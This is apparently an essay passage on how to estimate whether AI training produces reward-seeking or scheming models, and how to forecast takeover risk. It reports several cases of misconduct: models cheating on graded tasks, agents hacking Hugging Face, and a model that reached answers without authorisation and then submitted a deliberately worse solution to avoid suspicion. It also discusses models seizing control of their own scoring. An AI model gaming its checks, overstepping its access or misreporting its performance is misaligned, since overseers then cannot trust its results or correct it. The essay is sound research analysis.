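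The experiment also can't show how far the desire for marks extends. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

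This looks like one of Kokotajlo's if-else mixtures, with one goal for graded tasks and another for everything else. It is some evidence against the grader claim, which requires an AI that cares about its marks far into the future. Such an AI would have a reason to want control even when nobody was grading it, although it might turn down a poor opportunity and wait for a better one.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while working on a benchmark. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth attributes this and several other incidents to models maximising their test scores. That may be right, but an AI that wanted to complete its assigned task and didn't care whether anyone scored it could have done the same.

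The effect in o3 may also not be general. During a training course, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The result is some evidence against a general rule that such training produces reward-seekers, but not strong evidence, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their method working. They warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't changed its behaviour properly.

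Newer models cheat less often, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A lower rate could mean that a model no longer wants marks, or that it still wants them and has learned that cheating now loses marks.

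It isn't clear whether tests make models look better or worse behaved than they are in real use. Researchers have mostly worried that models behave better when they notice a test. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about how people oversee them obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the explanation may be what the models thought each test was for.

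### When training spreads a motive

Since one training run can't establish a general rule, researchers are also trying to work out when a trait should spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If individuals leave offspring in proportion to their fitness w, and offspring have the same trait z as their parents, the equation is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w,

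where Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. The full equation has another term for changes in the trait between parent and offspring.

For a model in training, the "individuals" are its answers and their fitness is the reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. The average success rate is then 54%. If training reinforces answers in proportion to their success, the share with such reasoning rises to 14/54, or about 26%, whether or not the reasoning caused the success.

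The researchers tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. They set up the training so that each pattern's score for a given answer stayed fixed, and only selection among answers could change how common the pattern was. A pattern's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether it became more common, but not by how much.

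Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework for measuring the separate pressures that make traits spread. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and van der Weij and colleagues think these measurements would give researchers a common way to test them.

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of when reward-seeking should emerge, with the hypothesis that more varied training makes it more likely. On a given task, the AI reasons about how to get reward with probability p. Its average score is a when it does and b when it doesn't, so

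expected reward = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose that p depends on an adjustable number z through an S-shaped logistic curve. A small increase in z then raises the expected reward at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (a − b).

Training raises p if reasoning about reward improves scores, but only slowly at first if p is tiny, because the AI rarely tries it. Meanwhile, the AI gets better at the task in other ways, which raises b and narrows the difference. If the difference closes early enough, reward-seeking stays rare.

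Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking. Suppose a habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from one kind of task to another, but ordinary skills don't carry over at all. With N kinds of task, the push toward reward-seeking is N times as strong, while each ordinary skill improves no faster than before. In the simplest version of this model, an AI that starts with half the tendency to seek reward needs about twice as many kinds of task before reward-seeking wins. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off, which is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

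The model makes unrealistic assumptions, as its author acknowledges, such as sorting every attempt into "reward-seeking" or "not". One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking, so varied training could strengthen harmless general skills too. The starting tendency also matters a great deal, and developers can influence it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what that training amplifies, and describes rich-get-richer dynamics.

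Even if these predictions are right, they also favour motives other than wanting marks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of simple motives that training rewards equally. For example, an AI that wanted developers to choose it for deployment would also try to score highly. The theory therefore raises the probability of the whole family, but gives little basis for dividing that probability among the motives in it.

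### Models that reason about their own training

A schemer has to consider how its behaviour in training will affect later versions of itself. Models already reason about their graders. According to an Anthropic report that Højmark and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated early in its training about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its answers accordingly. But an AI that wanted only high scores could also do this.

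A model's reasoning about the effects of training would be more informative. Suppose a model writes that giving the expected answer, instead of the one it believes is right, will prevent training from changing its goals, and then gives the expected answer.

An AI that wanted marks only for its current task would have no reason to care about future models, so this kind of reasoning would be evidence against that motive. It would be consistent with an AI that wants marks for all time, a schemer with some other goal, or an AI that sincerely wants to stay honest. The answer alone would not help, because the expected answer is also the one likely to score well. The forecaster would have to rely on the written reasoning, which Højmark and colleagues note often doesn't match what a model then does.

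They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its immediate score, and wasn't worried about losing it, would have submitted the perfect solution, so this one was at least considering what would happen if someone noticed.

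### The updated grader claim

The first part of the grader claim, that an unaligned AI seeks high marks as a final goal, had an illustrative probability of 30%. Suppose a forecaster learns that such an AI's behaviour depends strongly on what it thinks its grader wants, as o3's did late in training. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the unaligned AI wants most | Prior | Chance of this result | Posterior |
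| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High marks, as a final goal | 30% | 60% | 56% |
| Power for another goal, with marks as a means | 10% | 60% | 19% |
| A distorted version of its instructions | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Anything else | 40% | 10% | 12.5% |

The three rivals together have a prior of 70%, and their average chance of producing the result is

(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.2.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6 / 0.2, or 3. By Bayes' rule the odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of about 0.56. If the other two parts of the claim keep their values, the whole claim rises from 3% to

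0.56 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

The probability of scheming also nearly doubles, and marks as a final goal remain three times as likely as scheming.

The values of the other two parts might also change. The second part is that an AI that wants marks would take control to secure them, given a good chance. Qi's model seemed to pursue marks only where it could see a grader. If the forecaster decides that this is the usual form of reward-seeking and lowers the second part from 0.2 to 0.1, the probability of the whole claim falls to 2.8%. The same experiments can raise the probability that an AI wants marks without raising the probability that it would seize power for them.

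Two independent results, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the first part to 79%. But the o3 checkpoints and Redwood's cheating models went through the same test, so a flaw in it would affect both results. Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues also cite, is more independent because researchers looked inside the model. When they suppressed its representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This supports the view that the model uses its representation of a grader, but again does not show why.

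### Whether pessimists cite too little evidence

Experiments like these partly answer Barnett and colleagues' complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares support a claim about current training methods mainly with parables and analogies, and offer six examples from real models in an online appendix. Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training didn't cover, yet rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because training would produce friendly talk whatever the AI wanted. Barnett and colleagues call this reply unfalsifiable, since any observation would fit it.

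They compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Many motives could lead someone to share food, but without specific evidence the suspicion is silly. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because we dismiss the poisoning theory based on knowing a great deal about coworkers, hardly any of whom are murderers. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AIs, so the two sides disagree about the prior itself.

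The complaint about falsifiability is stronger. If an observation would raise a claim's probability, its absence has to lower it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that models would blackmail people in tests 60% of the time if they had alien motives, and 20% otherwise. Blackmail then has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.6 / 0.2) in favour of alien motives, and no blackmail has a ratio of 1/2 (0.4 / 0.8), so the forecaster has to update on either result.

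But the two effects needn't be the same size. If the figures were 3% and 1%, blackmail would still have a ratio of 3, but its absence would have a ratio of 0.97 / 0.99, which is almost no evidence. So pessimists can consistently treat one bad incident as more informative than a day without one, provided they expected bad incidents to be rare. They should say beforehand how often they expect such incidents, so that this isn't just an excuse made afterward.

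One reader of the essay thought the book's evidence was fairly weak but still meaningful, and that driving people to delusion or killing for self-preservation is at least somewhat alien. This reader also distrusted the essay because its authors run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Another reader replied that MIRI also depends financially on its conclusions. Both conflicts of interest are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but neither affects how likely an AI is to have a given motive.

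Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) are plausible future risks, because existing systems already show them. The o3 result fits that view at least as well as it fits the theory of alien drives. The result also came from a prediction that could have failed, since Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to widen the gap in the grader's favour, and the gap might have stayed flat, as it seems to have done in Olmo.

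How much such tests can establish depends partly on how suddenly AIs become powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will have to get alignment right on the first try, because evidence from AIs that are too weak to take over may not apply to ones that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs are about as powerful as Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. Such AIs would have real opportunities to resist control, so their behaviour would be much better evidence about their motives than anything available now.

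### Whether rival frameworks predict the same record

A more radical objection is that evidence may never settle the figure. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same value on the available evidence. The risk of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, although we have never watched it happen, because observations of orbits bear directly on it. The essay argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because frameworks that assign it a high probability and frameworks that assign it a low one both predict an ordinary record until the catastrophe happens. Each uneventful year therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1.

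Averaging over many models doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one group of models gives a risk of 80% and another gives 2% (again, invented figures). One forecaster's framework favours the first group by ten bits, and another's favours the second group by ten bits. If the evidence can shift the odds by at most two bits, the first forecaster will still estimate the overall risk at nearly 80%, and the second at about 2%. The invariance theorem limits how far the frameworks can differ, but the limit may be large.

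New evidence may also increase disagreement. If an AI finds many previously unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that capabilities are advancing faster than control, and another that governments will now take the danger seriously. If enough of the evidence is like this, the two will never agree.

The essay also considers defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Any program that classifies simulated futures by this definition will misclassify some of them, because it has to stop and answer at some point, and humanity might recover a moment later. This problem matters much less for the grader claim, which concerns what an AI would do with a good chance of taking control.

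The argument about evidence relies on the assumption in the essay's theorem that the evidence can barely distinguish the frameworks. The experiments above show that this isn't always true of motives. A model that follows its developers' intentions and one that follows its grader behave alike in ordinary training, but should behave differently once researchers reverse the models' beliefs about the grader. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour a great deal under this intervention, which provided evidence that another uneventful year of training wouldn't have.

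The essay is right so far about other distinctions. None of the experiments can show whether a model wants marks for their own sake or as a means to power, or what it would do with a real chance to take over. Two forecasters can therefore accept every result and still disagree on these points as much as they did before. Some results can also be interpreted in opposite ways, as the essay predicts. A pessimist may attribute falling rates of cheating to models learning to hide it, and an optimist to developers fixing the problem.

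The essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. One example is an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. For the grader claim, the two sides could agree on a test in which a model can secretly gain lasting control of its own scoring if it accepts a lower score now. They would have to state beforehand how often they expected an AI that wanted high scores for all time to accept, and how often a schemer or an AI with distorted instructions would. It would be difficult to design a test that the model doesn't recognise, but the result could at least move both sides' estimates in the same direction.

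### Ranges and single numbers

If the evidence only narrows a probability to a range, it may be more honest to report the range. Economists call this partial identification, a term the essay takes from the work of Charles Manski. For example, a forecaster might think that the prior for the grader claim's first part could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 to 5. The updated figure would then lie between 10% and 83%. With the other two parts fixed at 0.2 and 0.5, the probability of the whole claim would lie between 1% and about 8%, rather than at the single figure of 5.6%.

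Choosing the ends of a range takes as much judgment as choosing a single number, and each uncertain part of the claim makes the range wider. If the second part of the claim could also be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.4, the whole claim could be anywhere from 0.25% to about 17%. Each extreme requires every doubtful judgment to be wrong in the same direction, so most forecasters would consider the extremes less likely than the middle, but the range alone doesn't show this.

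A person can be willing to bet without having a single probability in mind, contrary to what the defender of counting arguments suggested with the billion-dollar bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the grader claim is true. Someone with a range of 1% to 8% might buy it for less than $1 and sell it for more than $8, but do neither at prices in between. Their bets then reveal two numbers, like a currency dealer's separate prices for buying and selling.

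That policy can cost money. If someone offers to sell them a ticket for $4 and later offers to buy one for $5, they may refuse both offers and miss a guaranteed $1 profit. Anyone with a single number would accept at least one of the offers. Someone with a range can avoid this loss if they know both offers are coming and consider them together. When they have to choose one side of a bet, they have to act as if they had a single number. But the choice may be close to arbitrary, and someone who picks 4% today might as easily have picked 6%.

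A more practical problem with bets about motives is that nobody can pay out until both sides agree on whether the claim turned out to be true. If an AI never got a chance to take control, the grader claim would remain unresolved. The bettors would need an observable test, just as the two frameworks do.

A single number is still useful for calculating how one part of a forecast affects the whole. For a decision, trying several values from the range is often better. The essay notes that Bostrom does this in a recent paper on when to build superintelligence, where he considers risks of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without committing to one. If a laboratory would run the same test for hidden reward-seeking at 1% as at 8%, it can go ahead without settling the figure. If its decision would change at 3%, the most useful evidence would show whether the figure is above or below that.
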